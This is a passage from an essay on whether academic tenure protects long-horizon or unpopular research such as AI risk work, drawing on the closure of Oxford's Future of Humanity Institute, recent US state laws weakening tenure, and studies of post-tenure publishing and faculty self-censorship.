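However, British universities can make permanent staff redundant, and closing an institute is an obvious occasion to do so. American tenure would have been stronger, because the AAUP's rules would have required Oxford to look for another post for each tenured professor. The professors might then have kept their salaries but lost their colleagues, their administrators and the right to raise money together. The Guardian story *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* reported that Bostrom resigned from Oxford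 after the closure, so he still had a university position at that point.

FHI might also have hired different people if every job had been permanent. Sandberg defends the short contracts because they let the institute take chances on unusual candidates, and he estimates that only about 30 percent had their contracts extended. He also says the faculty made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy. If hiring panels had been filling permanent posts, they would probably have chosen fewer people and safer ones. A few permanent posts for senior researchers, with short contracts for everyone else, might have worked better, but Sandberg puts more weight on long-term funding with few restrictions on topic.

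Much of the work survived elsewhere. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit. The philosopher Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford to work on AI governance. But researchers from many fields lost a place to work on questions that no department wanted.

### State laws that weaken tenure

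Oxford closed FHI without changing anyone's legal rights, but several US states have passed laws that weaken tenure itself. The American Historical Association's *AHA Advocacy Guide* lists such laws in Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, North Dakota and Ohio, and Stateline's *Public universities face escalating involvement from state lawmakers* describes others in Texas and Tennessee. These laws apply only to public institutions.

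| State | Measure | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 2022 law | Regular reviews of tenured professors |
| Texas | Senate Bill 18 (2023) | Wider grounds for dismissal |
| Texas | Senate Bill 37 (2025) | More power over courses and senior appointments for boards that the governor appoints |
| Indiana | 2024 law | Reviews every five years that cover "intellectual diversity" |
| Ohio | Senate Bill 1 (2025) | Annual evaluations that can lead to a review and dismissal |
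| North Dakota | House Bill 1437 (2025) | Reviews every five years, with possible dismissal |
| Kentucky | House Bill 424 (2025) | Productivity assessments every four years, with possible dismissal |
| Kentucky | House Bill 490 (2026) | Layoffs of tenured staff for financial reasons |
| Tennessee | House Bill 2194 (2026) | Dismissal for misconduct without review by other professors |
| Oklahoma | Executive order (2026) | No tenure for new hires at regional universities and community colleges |

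A 2026 Kentucky law lets university boards lay off tenured professors on 30 days' notice for "bona fide financial reasons," which include low enrollment in a major, according to an Inside Higher Ed report quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). This standard is much looser than the AAUP's standard of financial exigency. The legislature enacted the law over the governor's veto. The law may matter most to small fields, and a philosopher of AI risk in a department with few students has more to fear from it than a computer scientist does.

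Tennessee's law removes much of the procedure that distinguishes tenure from an ordinary job. Inside Higher Ed's *What to Do After the Anti-Tenure Law Passes* (2026) reports that the law lets one administrator dismiss tenured faculty and deletes the section of state law detailing their hearing procedures. The official summary on BillTrack50's *TN SB2259* (2026) describes the law more mildly, saying that university boards must distinguish tenure decisions from disciplinary ones.

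Oklahoma's research universities keep tenure but must review professors every five years (AcademicJobs, *US States Targeting Higher Ed Tenure*). Governing boards elsewhere have added reviews without waiting for a law. The University of Alabama System adopted a five-year cycle in August 2026 (Everett, 2026, *UA System trustees put tenured professors under five-year review*), and Auburn's trustees approved a six-year cycle in November (Greenberg, 2026, *Tenured Auburn Faculty Must Undergo Review Every 6 Years*). In Utah, the legislature's auditor has recommended an easier process for firing tenured professors and a possible ban on universities offering more protection than state law does (Quinn, 2026, *Utah Legislative Audit Suggests Reducing Tenure Protections*).

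Frequent reviews are especially hard on slow research. In Ohio, a tenured professor whose annual score falls below expectations in two of the last three years must undergo a review that can end in dismissal. If someone on a slow project has a 20 percent chance of a bad score each year, independent of the other years, the chance of triggering a review within ten years is about 40 percent. Good teaching may keep the scores up, and a review needn't end in dismissal, but a professor who wants to avoid one has a reason to publish something safe every year. If Toronto had reviewed its tenured professors every five years, Hinton would have faced about five reviews there before his networks succeeded.

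Politicians can also pressure a university directly. In September 2025 Texas State University fired Tom Alter, a tenured historian, after he spoke about anarchist organizing at an online socialist conference that he attended in a personal capacity. The university's president announced the dismissal on Facebook and accused him of inciting violence. *Texas's Blue Wave Could Help Ousted Professors Win Cases* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Alter was still suing to get his job back fourteen months later. Tenure gives him grounds to sue, but it didn't keep him in his job during the lawsuit.

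Texas may now become friendlier to professors. Democrats won the governorship, the attorney general's office and the state House in November 2026. Quinn and Whitford (2026), in *Democrats' Texas Takeover Could Reshape Boards and More*, expect the largest effects to be on board appointments, new laws and lawsuits. But Republicans still hold the state Senate, so repealing the existing laws would need some of their votes.

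None of these measures singles out AI research, and the Texas dismissals that Stateline and Whitford describe followed disputes about politics and gender. Hank Reichman, a former chair of an AAUP committee on academic freedom, told Stateline that he had also seen interference in medicine and other sciences. AI risk researchers could become targets if they criticize a company that a governor wants to attract to the state. The 2023 Texas law lets a university dismiss a tenured professor for unprofessional conduct that harms the institution, and a donor angered by a researcher's public warning could argue that it fits that description.

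Tenure can also become less common without any new law. At California State University, the share of faculty with tenure or on the tenure track fell from 66.6 percent in 2004 to 54.4 percent in 2021, according to the AAUP's *The End of Faculty Tenure and the Transformation of Higher Education*. Between 2011 and 2021, the university added about 1,000 full-time-equivalent tenured or tenure-track posts and 3,000 lecturer posts. A young researcher there is less likely to get a protected post, even if the protection is as strong as ever.

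### Why defenders still put the job first

Defenders of tenure can answer that it was never meant to pay for research. The American Historical Association says tenure's central purpose is to prevent universities from dismissing people for political or ideological reasons. A professor who loses a grant can try another funder, but may never find another post after being dismissed. Edward Fry found money elsewhere when his test of Bell's theorem met resistance at the National Science Foundation, but John Clauser never got a faculty job.

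This argument is strong when several funders judge proposals independently. If each has a 20 percent chance of accepting a proposal, five applications give a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The odds are much worse when the funders consult the same skeptical reviewers, or when only two or three funders support the field. FHI, by contrast, had found a generous funder, but the faculty wouldn't let it spend the money. A tenured professor can at least keep drawing a salary while waiting for a new dean or looking for a post at another university.

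A theorist can keep working without a grant, but an experimentalist may lose a whole team while waiting for one. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within five years also have little time to reapply after repeated rejections.

### Other ways to protect the work

In a 2022 survey cited by the AAUP, 60 percent of chief academic officers favored long-term contracts over the existing tenure system. But like tenure, such contracts would pay only the researcher.

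**Long fellowships** support a person rather than a project, so the researcher can change direction without asking reviewers again. Hinton's CIFAR fellowships and Bengio's Canada Research Chair worked this way. Some evidence, mostly from biology, suggests that such fellowships encourage bolder work. Funders have begun to offer fellowships in AI too. In November 2025, the University of Oxford announced that two of its researchers had won AI2050 fellowships from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. A fellow usually still needs a job and an office at a university, and someone eventually decides whether to renew the fellowship.

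**Endowed institutes** can pay for a whole team, in principle forever, because they spend only the income from a fund, but a donor must first provide that fund. The technology billionaire Larry Ellison planned to invest £10 billion over a decade in a research institute at Oxford. Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* reports that he is reducing those plans and that the institute's president left after a clash over the "downgraded vision." An institute inside a university also needs the university's permission to hire, which FHI lost.

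Nonprofits can hire whom they like and move quickly. Bengio, who turned to AI risk late in his career, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build AI that makes predictions about the world but can't act on its own. It started with $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bengio said this would pay for about 18 months of basic research, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. The original money would therefore run out around the end of 2026.

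LawZero's budget also shows how expensive it would be to fund a whole laboratory permanently. Its $30 million over 18 months is $20 million a year, which would require a $500 million endowment paying out 4 percent annually. A professor who costs $250,000 a year would need an endowment of $6.25 million, so the same fund could permanently support 80 professors, but it would leave no money for their experiments.

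| Arrangement | Researcher's salary | Team and equipment | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Until retirement | Not covered | The university, for cause, closure or financial crisis |
| Long fellowship | Usually years, not decades | Sometimes covered in part | The funder, at renewal |
| Endowed institute | As long as the institute employs the person | Covered up to the fund's income | The host university or the institute's board |
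| Donor-funded nonprofit | While donations last | Covered while donations last | The donors or the nonprofit's board |

Senior researchers can combine these arrangements. Bengio is still a professor in Montreal, so his livelihood need not depend on LawZero's fundraising. Vivalt explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took leave from the University of Toronto to run that institute, which left her a post to return to. Assistant professors can rarely do the same while the tenure clock is running, and the people they would hire have no such post.

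## Whether researchers take more risks after tenure

A professor with tenure can take risks, but may also carry on with safe work or do less research. Several teams have compared the papers professors publish before and after tenure to see which happens. They all have to measure risk indirectly, because nobody records the projects that professors considered and rejected. Some count citations, expecting risky research to produce more successes and more failures. Others measure how unusual a paper's sources are.

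### Output and hit papers

Tripodi and colleagues have the largest sample of tenured professors, 12,611 people in 15 disciplines, whom they followed from five years before tenure to five years after. The sample includes the sciences, engineering and the social sciences but not philosophy, so it provides no evidence about philosophers of AI risk.

On average, publication rates climb steeply during probation, peak in the year before tenure and stay close to that peak afterward. Output falls after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. It holds steady in the other ten disciplines, including computer science, and most professors in these disciplines publish more per year than they did before tenure. Researchers in these ten disciplines mostly work in laboratories, with large teams and heavy reliance on grants, so tenured professors still have students to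 train and funders to satisfy. Hardly anyone in any discipline stops publishing, which is evidence against the fear that tenured professors will stop working.

Professors also get older during those eleven years, so Tripodi and colleagues checked whether age could explain the pattern. People who got tenure 6 years after the doctorate and people who got it after 14 years showed the same turn at the tenure date. The team then looked at several groups outside the tenure track:

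- graduates with the same field and doctoral year who did not have tenure by the end of the period
- graduates of American programs who moved to Britain, Germany or France
- graduates who joined US government organizations such as national laboratories
- staff at two large American universities whose posts were not eligible for tenure

Output in these groups changed smoothly, without a similar turn. The tenure decision therefore seems to affect how much people publish and when, although tenure is not randomly assigned and people on the tenure track may differ from the others. Publication rates also become more alike as the vote approaches and spread out again afterward, as if everyone had been working toward the same standard.

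Professors publish fewer hit papers per year after tenure, and hits make up a smaller share of their output. The team defined hits as the most cited 5 percent of papers in their subfield and year. Professors also tend to publish their most cited paper of the eleven-year period before tenure rather than after it. Among comparable researchers outside the tenure track, the most cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers.

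Part of this decline is probably a selection effect. Suppose 100 equally able assistant professors each have a 50 percent chance of a hit during probation, and the same chance in the six years after it. If the university gives tenure only to people with a hit, about 50 will get tenure, and only about 25 of them will have another hit in the next six years. The group's hit rate halves even though nobody has changed how they work. Real committees consider much more than one paper, but they favor people whose early work was well received.

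### Novelty and new topics

Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty by looking at the pairs of journals in each paper's reference list. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs appear together less often than chance would predict. For example, a paper that cites both a machine learning journal and an arms control journal would probably qualify.

The team found that a professor's papers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel after tenure than before, after allowing for differences between subfields. When they allowed for differences between journals instead, the increase was 0.7 points. The first estimate is based on about 407,000 papers, or roughly 32 per professor. If half of those appeared after tenure, the 1.6-point increase amounts to one extra novel paper for every four professors over five years, and the 0.7-point increase to one for every nine. Both estimates pool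 all 15 disciplines, so the effect in computer science may differ.

Novelty also rises gradually, with no obvious break at tenure like the one in output. Age or experience could easily explain a gradual rise. Tripodi and colleagues used the groups outside the tenure track to test output and the timing of the most cited paper, but not novelty, so those comparisons don't rule out either explanation.

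The change in topics looks larger. For the 8,963 professors with at least five papers both before and after tenure, the team grouped each person's papers into topics by linking papers that share references. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped at least one. Nearly everyone kept at least one old topic. Without the papers on new topics, output would have fallen after tenure in every discipline, including computer science.

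Papers on new topics were more novel than papers on old ones. They were also more likely to become hits than professors' post-tenure papers on their old topics, but less likely than their pre-tenure papers on those topics. This is consistent with professors changing topics as their old ones become less fruitful. But the two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of researchers take up a new topic in any five-year period, with or without tenure. The new topic may also be close to the old one. A computer vision researcher who moves from recognizing faces to recognizing tumors might count as changing topics, though the move carries little risk.

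### Economists after tenure

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, came to a gloomier conclusion. They collected by hand the career histories of everyone who passed through the top 50 American economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Their main analysis follows 980 people who got tenure before 2004, from five years before tenure to ten years after. It counts papers in 51 leading journals and divides the credit among co-authors. A "home run" is a paper among the most cited 10 percent of its year, and a "bomb" is one among the least cited 10 percent.

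In the two years after tenure, the number of papers published per year and the number of very highly cited papers per year both fell by about 30 percent. Over the next eight years, total papers fell by another 15 percent and very highly cited papers by another 35 percent, while poorly cited papers rose by 35 percent. A paper's chance of being very highly cited dropped from 20 percent in the tenure year to 15 percent ten years later.

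Brogaard and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that economists take fewer risks once they have tenure. On their view, bolder research should produce more papers at both extremes, and they found more only at the bottom. They also tested several other explanations:

- **Committee work and other duties.** A busy professor should drop the least promising projects first, so bombs should become rarer.
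- **Slow recognition.** When they kept only papers that had had at least ten years to collect citations, home runs fell by the same 35 percent.
- **Too generous a definition of success.** Papers in the top 5 percent fell by 29 percent in the first two years and by another 32 percent in the next eight.
- **Weaker departments.** People who began their careers at ten elite universities showed the same pattern.

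Selection also explains less of this long decline than it does in the example of the 100 assistant professors. Papers that helped someone win tenure would have appeared by about the tenure year, but home runs kept falling for a decade.

Brogaard and colleagues also asked whether tenured professors were more likely to publish with a new co-author, in a new journal or in a new subject area. When they compared professors with their own earlier records, the differences were all about one percentage point or less, too small to distinguish from zero.

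This result can be consistent with the finding that two-thirds of professors take up a new topic, because the economists' test used only 12 broad areas and assigned them by journal. A labor economist who starts studying how AI affects wages, but still publishes in the same labor journals, would count as taking up a new topic without changing area. The two studies' results on output are consistent, since Tripodi and colleagues also found a decline in some disciplines, including economics.

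### Why citation counts cannot settle it

We would also expect more failures if professors did take more risks. A hypothetical example shows how boldness and carelessness can produce the same record. Suppose a professor writes ten papers before tenure, each with a 20 percent chance of being a home run and a 10 percent chance of being a bomb. The expected result is two home runs and one bomb.

In a hypothetical example, a careless professor writes ten easy papers after tenure, each with a 15 percent chance of major success and a 20 percent chance of failure. A bold professor writes five papers like those written before tenure and five risky ones. Each risky paper has a 10 percent chance of major success and a 30 percent chance of failure, but a major success from a risky paper is worth ten from ordinary papers.

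| Ten papers | Expected home runs | Expected bombs | Value in ordinary home runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tenure | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After tenure, careless | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| After tenure, bold | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |

The two professors have identical counts after tenure, and both look worse than before. But the bold professor's work is now worth three times as much as the earlier papers, while the careless professor's is worth less. The argument that risk-taking should produce more home runs assumes that a risky paper is more likely to be a home run. Manso's model assumes it is less likely, so a professor who begins to explore should succeed less often at first.

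Researchers could distinguish the two professors by measuring how important each success was, provided that other scientists recognized it in time. Ten years is a reasonable wait for most economics papers, but work on neural networks took much longer to be recognized. Many failures are also never published. A mathematician who spends four years on a proof that doesn't work may publish nothing, and in the data those years look the same as idleness.

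Measures of novelty help distinguish risk-taking from laziness because they depend on the sources a paper combines, so a paper can be novel even if nobody cites it. A professor who had stopped trying would have little reason to combine unusual sources. More novelty and fewer highly cited papers therefore fit risk-taking somewhat better than laziness, but the rise in novelty is small and may have little to do with tenure.

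### Fellowships that tolerate failure

The clearest evidence that security encourages bold research comes from grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funds people rather than projects, supports them for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure, though it eventually reviews them. The NIH funds work set out in advance, reviews grants for renewal sooner and is less tolerant of failure.

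The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also published more papers that did poorly by the standard of their own earlier work, and they moved into new subjects. Brogaard and colleagues looked for this increase at both extremes among economists and did not find it. The HHMI results also fit Manso's theory, since HHMI is patient early on and demands results later.

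The comparison is not an experiment. HHMI tries to pick exceptional people and funds them generously, and statistical matching on past records may miss promise that its reviewers could see. But the comparison is between two kinds of research funding, so it suggests that an experimentalist who wants to take risks should care about the terms of a grant at least as much as the terms of the job.

### The penalty for changing subject

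Someone who follows the advice to wait will have to change subject after tenure, and researchers' work usually has less impact when they do that. Hill and colleagues (2025), in the *Nature* article *The pivot penalty in research*, compared the sources cited in each new paper with those in the same researcher's earlier work, across millions of papers. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. It also affected scientists who turned to COVID-19 research during the pandemic, even though the subject was highly topical.

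In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the study neglected the benefits of changing subject. The reviewer also asked whether the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain the results, and questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field. Timing matters most for slow research, because early citation counts would undervalue a change of subject whose benefits took fifteen years to appear.

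*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that even applicants to doctoral programs, who have little expertise or reputation to lose, faced a penalty in admissions for changing discipline. Those who got in were less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their discipline, and no more likely to have exceptional impact. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. If the same is true of AI risk, a recommendation from one established researcher would help a newcomer a good deal.

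The penalty can also reverse when a whole field changes direction. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, just before neural networks became dominant in the field. They used a language model to score how closely each year's papers resembled a researcher's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

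Before 2013, staying close to earlier work made little difference to citations. Afterward, an extra 10 points of similarity was associated with a drop of about 2 percentile points in citation rank and about 0.3 more papers a year at these conferences, after controlling for past impact and collaborators. Researchers who had been successful before the change adapted more slowly.

Bao and colleagues' results suggest that a tenure committee that counts papers would have rewarded researchers for staying with methods that were losing influence, though the study did not measure tenure. Successful researchers were also slow to respond, so people who expect to become more adventurous after ten years of success may be wrong.

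This precedent is a better guide for people who join the popular experimental side of AI risk research today than for people who choose a question their colleagues dismiss. The researchers in the study moved toward a subject that was becoming fashionable. The study also tracked only papers at the leading conferences, so someone who left machine learning to write about treaties would have dropped out of the data.

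### Age, novelty and disruption

Aging seems to change research in some of the same ways as tenure. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published the largest study of this in *Science* in May 2026. They analyzed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three papers, according to Steimer (2026), *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. Scientists' papers became more novel but less disruptive as their careers went on. They call a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the older work behind it, as if it had replaced that work.

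The gradual rise in novelty that Tripodi and colleagues found may owe little to tenure if novelty rises with age among scientists in general, most of whom never held an American tenured post. More novelty also may not mean more ambitious research. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found, in a sample of nearly 41 million papers, that novel papers tend to be less disruptive. When revisions made a paper's sources more unusual, the paper usually became less disruptive too. A tenured professor who combines more distant fields may therefore be less likely to produce disruptive work.

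The average age of the papers scientists cite also increases by about one month for each year of their career. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found that scientists return more often to familiar topics as they age, and are more likely to criticize papers by people younger than themselves. Scientists who changed topics, moved to new institutions or worked with younger co-authors cited newer work than those who didn't. Computer scientists cited the most recent literature of any field, about seven years old on average, but they too cited older work as they aged.

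A study that compared early drafts with published versions found that older reviewers push authors to cite older work, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site. This may hurt a young field such as AI risk research more than an established one, because it has few old papers to cite and few senior reviewers of its own.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the study's main measure. The index sorts later papers into three groups. Let a be the number that cite the paper but none of its sources, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the sources. The index is then

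D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

They point out that a paper scores 0.33 if only three later papers count toward its score, two that cite it without its sources and one that cites both. Suppose instead that 600 later papers cite an influential work without its sources, 400 cite both, and 9,000 cite only the sources. That work scores 200/10,000, or 0.02, even though 1,000 papers cite it.

The results by country are also hard to believe. Using the study's own data, Larrègue and Gingras found the highest shares of disruptive papers in Iraq, at 57.5 percent, and Nigeria, at 56 percent. China's share was 26.9 percent, though its scientists were about the same academic age. Small or poorly funded research systems tended to score high, perhaps because researchers there cite local work instead of well-known foreign papers.

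Since 1994, American universities have been unable to force professors to retire at 70, so tenure can last as long as the professor wants. The *Science* team concluded that this change caused American scientists to cite older work than British scientists did. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was statistically significant in only two years and came to about three or four months. In another database, the average age of references from 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. References had also been getting older in both countries long before 1994.

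These objections badly weaken the case against long tenured careers, but the evidence for an age effect doesn't depend entirely on the disputed index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) tested four citation measures over at least ten years, and all four declined with academic age. The measures related to disruption fell most, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that they capture the ability to found new lines of research. Younger scientists' papers seem to have a different kind of influence, but it would be rash to conclude that scientists have lost their chance of an important idea by the time they get tenure.

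### What carries over to AI risk research

None of these studies examines AI risk research, and their measures of risk capture only part of what makes it dangerous to a career. Novelty is a poor guide to unpopularity. A paper that combines machine learning with economics to predict prices may cite an unusual mix of journals, and so count as novel, yet be popular with the whole department. A paper on whether AI systems would resist being switched off may cite only ordinary machine learning papers, and so count as conventional, even though half the department thinks the question is silly. Professors could therefore become much more willing to offend their colleagues after tenure without any change in their novelty scores.

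The studies of tenure also follow only people who won it. They leave out researchers whose departments rejected them for working on a strange question, and those who left because they expected to be rejected. Perhaps the people who won tenure enjoy the kind of work that committees like. A researcher who has suppressed an interest in AI risk for six years might change direction much more sharply than the average professor. Five years after tenure is also too soon to see the results of most long-horizon research.

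In the earlier comparison, even with long timelines and a large tenure penalty, waiting until after tenure to work on AI risk was better only if the researcher had more than about a 62 percent chance of following through. Two-thirds of professors take up some new topic after tenure, which is barely above that threshold, and most of those topics are probably much closer to their old work than AI risk would be. Someone with a firm plan is probably more likely than average to follow through, but cannot count on tenure to change their direction.

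The penalty for changing subject makes waiting even less attractive. The same comparison valued a tenured year equally for both researchers, although the one who waited would be new to the subject. If inexperience made that researcher's tenured years about 23 percent less valuable, waiting would have no advantage. Someone who starts as an assistant professor may also have to change subject, but can get through the difficult early years sooner.

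Nearly all professors keep at least one of their old topics after tenure. A researcher who wants to work on AI risk at 45 therefore has a good reason to make it one of their topics before the tenure vote, even if it is only a small part of their file. This goes against Carroll's warning about dabbling, but the danger is smaller if the topic fits the rest of their work.

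## Whether tenured academics speak more freely

Professors who keep to familiar research after tenure might still become more willing to speak in public. Testifying to legislators takes a day or two and doesn't require learning a new subject or winning a grant. Several teams have surveyed academics about what they hold back and why, but none asked about AI risk. The surveys rely on self-reports, and none followed the same people before and after a tenure vote.

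### Caution after tenure

Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson (2006), in *Is tenure justified?*, asked 1,004 randomly selected faculty members at top-ranked institutions how their colleagues would typically respond to dilemmas such as whether to teach a course that colleagues dislike, publish a controversial finding, or report someone for misusing grant money. The survey experimentally varied several factors at once, and respondents also predicted what they would do themselves.

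They expected full professors to use their academic freedom more than anyone of lower rank. Full professor is the highest regular rank, usually reached some years after getting tenure as an associate professor. The promotion brings more pay and prestige but no extra job security. Tenured associate professors resembled untenured assistant professors more than they resembled full professors. There were few differences between men and women, or between types of institution.

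Ceci and Williams described the results in a Chronicle of Higher Education article, which Soltan's *Even With Tenure, Profs Pissing Their Pants* (2007) quotes. They wrote that the biggest increase in boldness came with promotion to full professor, usually 12 to 20 years after the doctorate. Someone who finishes a doctorate in 2027 would reach that rank between 2039 and 2047.

They blamed the promotion to full professor, because associate professors still need their colleagues' approval to get it. If they are right, a researcher who waits for tenure before speaking about AI risk will then have a new reason to wait. Fuller (2006), in *American ambivalence toward academic freedom*, blames the length of probation. He argues that such long, close scrutiny by departments creates a pressure to conform that has lasting effects. He would shorten probation and let a higher level of the university decide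 on tenure.

Soltan, an English professor, thinks instead that most professors were timid to begin with and chose the job for its security. This doesn't easily explain why full professors would be bolder than associates, unless bold people are more likely to win promotion or people grow bolder with age. If associates hold back because they want promotion, those who have given up on it should speak as freely as full professors, which could be tested.

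Respondents also thought that other people would act more boldly than they themselves would. If their predictions about themselves were accurate, professors overestimate one another's courage. Professors who are worried about an AI company may therefore each wait for a braver colleague to speak.

These are all predictions about hypothetical cases, and a professor who expects to stay silent might speak out when a real company does something alarming. In *Tenure and academic freedom* (2007), a reply to critics, Ceci and his co-authors agreed that the subject needed more research but still concluded that tenure serves its original purpose poorly at top-ranked institutions.

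Ceci and Williams accepted that tenure protects the few professors brave enough to teach or publish highly controversial material. Tenure may matter even if it changes what only a few professors do. Suppose 1 in 100 untenured professors would publicly accuse a company of endangering people, and 3 in 100 tenured ones would. Tenure would triple the number of warnings, but the difference would barely show in a survey of average attitudes.

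### Psychologists and taboo conclusions

In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark and colleagues (2024) asked about actual beliefs rather than imaginary dilemmas. They surveyed nearly 500 professors at leading universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds* (2024). The professors rated, from 0 to 100, their reluctance to share their views on ten conclusions, such as that men and women evolved different psychological characteristics.

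Tenured professors averaged 40.01 for self-censorship and untenured professors averaged 40.55. The two groups did not differ in how much they feared any of the consequences in the survey, including dismissal. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure may make no difference because it doesn't protect people from the ostracism, stigma and social media attacks they fear most.

The comparison is less precise than those decimals suggest. Only about 107 respondents were untenured, so a difference of five or six points in either direction is still possible. The team also inferred tenure from rank, counting every associate, full and emeritus professor as tenured, and any errors in that classification would tend to hide a real difference.

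Tenured professors may also have held more views that they wanted to hide. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who believed the conclusion censored themselves more. Men were more likely than women to believe most of the conclusions, and they were also older, so they were probably more common among the tenured. A fairer comparison would match tenured and untenured professors who hold the same beliefs.

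Few of the professors wanted to silence anyone. On another 100-point scale, their average desire to discourage research was below 10 for seven of the ten conclusions and never above 23. Clark told Times Higher Education that a vocal minority, whom most of their peers dislike, had intimidated the majority into silence. Something similar could happen with AI risk, since a researcher who hears two colleagues mock the subject may not know that the other twenty don't object to it.

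### Larger surveys

*Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024) reports the most recent large survey to separate tenured from untenured faculty. It covered 6,269 faculty members at 55 American colleges and universities and was conducted for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonprofit that campaigns for free speech. In every professional setting the survey covered, faculty without tenure were more likely than tenured faculty to censor themselves.

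The gaps were small, however. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *A Growing Number of Faculty Feel Censored* reports a 9-point gap in hiding political views and a 5-point gap in self-censorship in emails or class discussions. In an earlier FIRE survey of nearly 1,500 faculty, 42 percent of untenured and 31 percent of tenured respondents censored themselves, according to the same magazine's *Significant Amount of Faculty Today Self-Censor Due to Fears of Reprisal*. Even if tenure caused that whole difference, it would have removed only about a quarter of the self-censorship.

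These results are compatible with the psychology survey, which was too small to reliably detect a 5-point gap. The two studies used different scales, but together they suggest that tenure has at most a modest effect on how freely the average professor speaks.

Only 5.57 percent of the people Honeycutt invited took part in the survey. Professors who were angry about campus speech may have been more likely to reply, and frightened ones less likely. One respondent waited two weeks before daring to fill in the questionnaire. If frightened assistant professors were the least likely to reply, the real gap is larger than the measured one. The untenured group also combines people on the tenure track with people on short contracts, who don't face a tenure vote.

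The AAUP took part in another national survey between December 2023 and February 2024. The summary, AAC&U's *Academic Freedom and Civil Discourse in Higher Education*, compares faculty by length of service rather than tenure. Of those who had joined their institution by 2017, 44 percent said they were less free to speak as citizens than six or seven years earlier. Of more recent arrivals, who had less time to look back on, 23 percent said they had become less free. Long service often goes with tenure, but this is weak evidence that tenured professors feel less free, because the two groups were looking back over different lengths of time.

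The survey is more useful for comparing speech with research. A third of respondents had at least occasionally faced restrictions on what they could say on social media, but only 14 percent had faced them on research topics or conclusions. The AAUP's *New Report Reveals Stark Concerns About Academic Freedom at Yale* describes a similar pattern. Of 177 respondents there, nearly half had stepped back from public engagement, while one in five had abandoned scholarship on controversial topics. Both figures were higher for untenured faculty. Academics under pressure seem to give up public speech before research.

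### Which fears tenure removes

Clark and colleagues asked the psychologists how much they worried about nine consequences of sharing their beliefs openly. The last column of the table shows what tenure can do about each one.

| Feared consequence | Average concern (0–100) | Does tenure help? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social media | 64 | No |
| Ostracism by peers | 55 | No |
| Stigma or insulting labels | 53 | No |
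| Career-damaging bias | 45 | Partly: no more tenure vote, but peers still judge grants and papers |
| Harm to students and colleagues | 41 | No |
| Student boycotts | 41 | Only if they threaten the professor's job |
| Disciplinary action | 32 | Partly: it is harder to impose the most serious penalties |
| Physical violence | 27 | No |
| Dismissal | 18 | Yes, in most cases |

Dismissal was the smallest worry even among untenured professors, who averaged 20, compared with 17 for tenured professors. Some untenured respondents may not have counted a lost tenure vote or an expired contract as getting fired. But untenured professors were also no more worried than tenured ones about career-damaging bias.

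Even when the average risk is low, it can be serious for academics on short contracts. An opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed describes the case of Gregory Manco, a visiting assistant professor of mathematics at St. Joseph's University, who criticized reparations for slavery on his personal Twitter account. The university put him on leave and investigated him. It found no grounds for discipline but did not renew his contract, and he sued. Collin College in Texas declined to renew the contracts of three professors who had criticized its COVID-19 policies. Both institutions would have found it harder to remove a tenured professor.

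Tenure gives less protection against penalties short of dismissal, which can still lead a professor to stop saying anything controversial. After Stuart Reges, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, put a parody of the university's statement about Native American land in his syllabus, the university created a second section of his class under another teacher. It also investigated him for a year, according to Honeycutt, whose organization supported Reges's lawsuit.

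FIRE's *Sanctioned Scholars* (2025) surveyed academics whom critics had tried to get punished for their speech between 2020 and 2024. Of the 635 invited, 209 replied. Forty percent said people at work had shunned them, and 20 percent had lost their jobs. One professor, who could not meet eight doctoral students in the office for nine months, said the students suffered most. FIRE did not report the results by tenure, and severe cases are probably overrepresented, but losing a job was clearly a real risk for this group.

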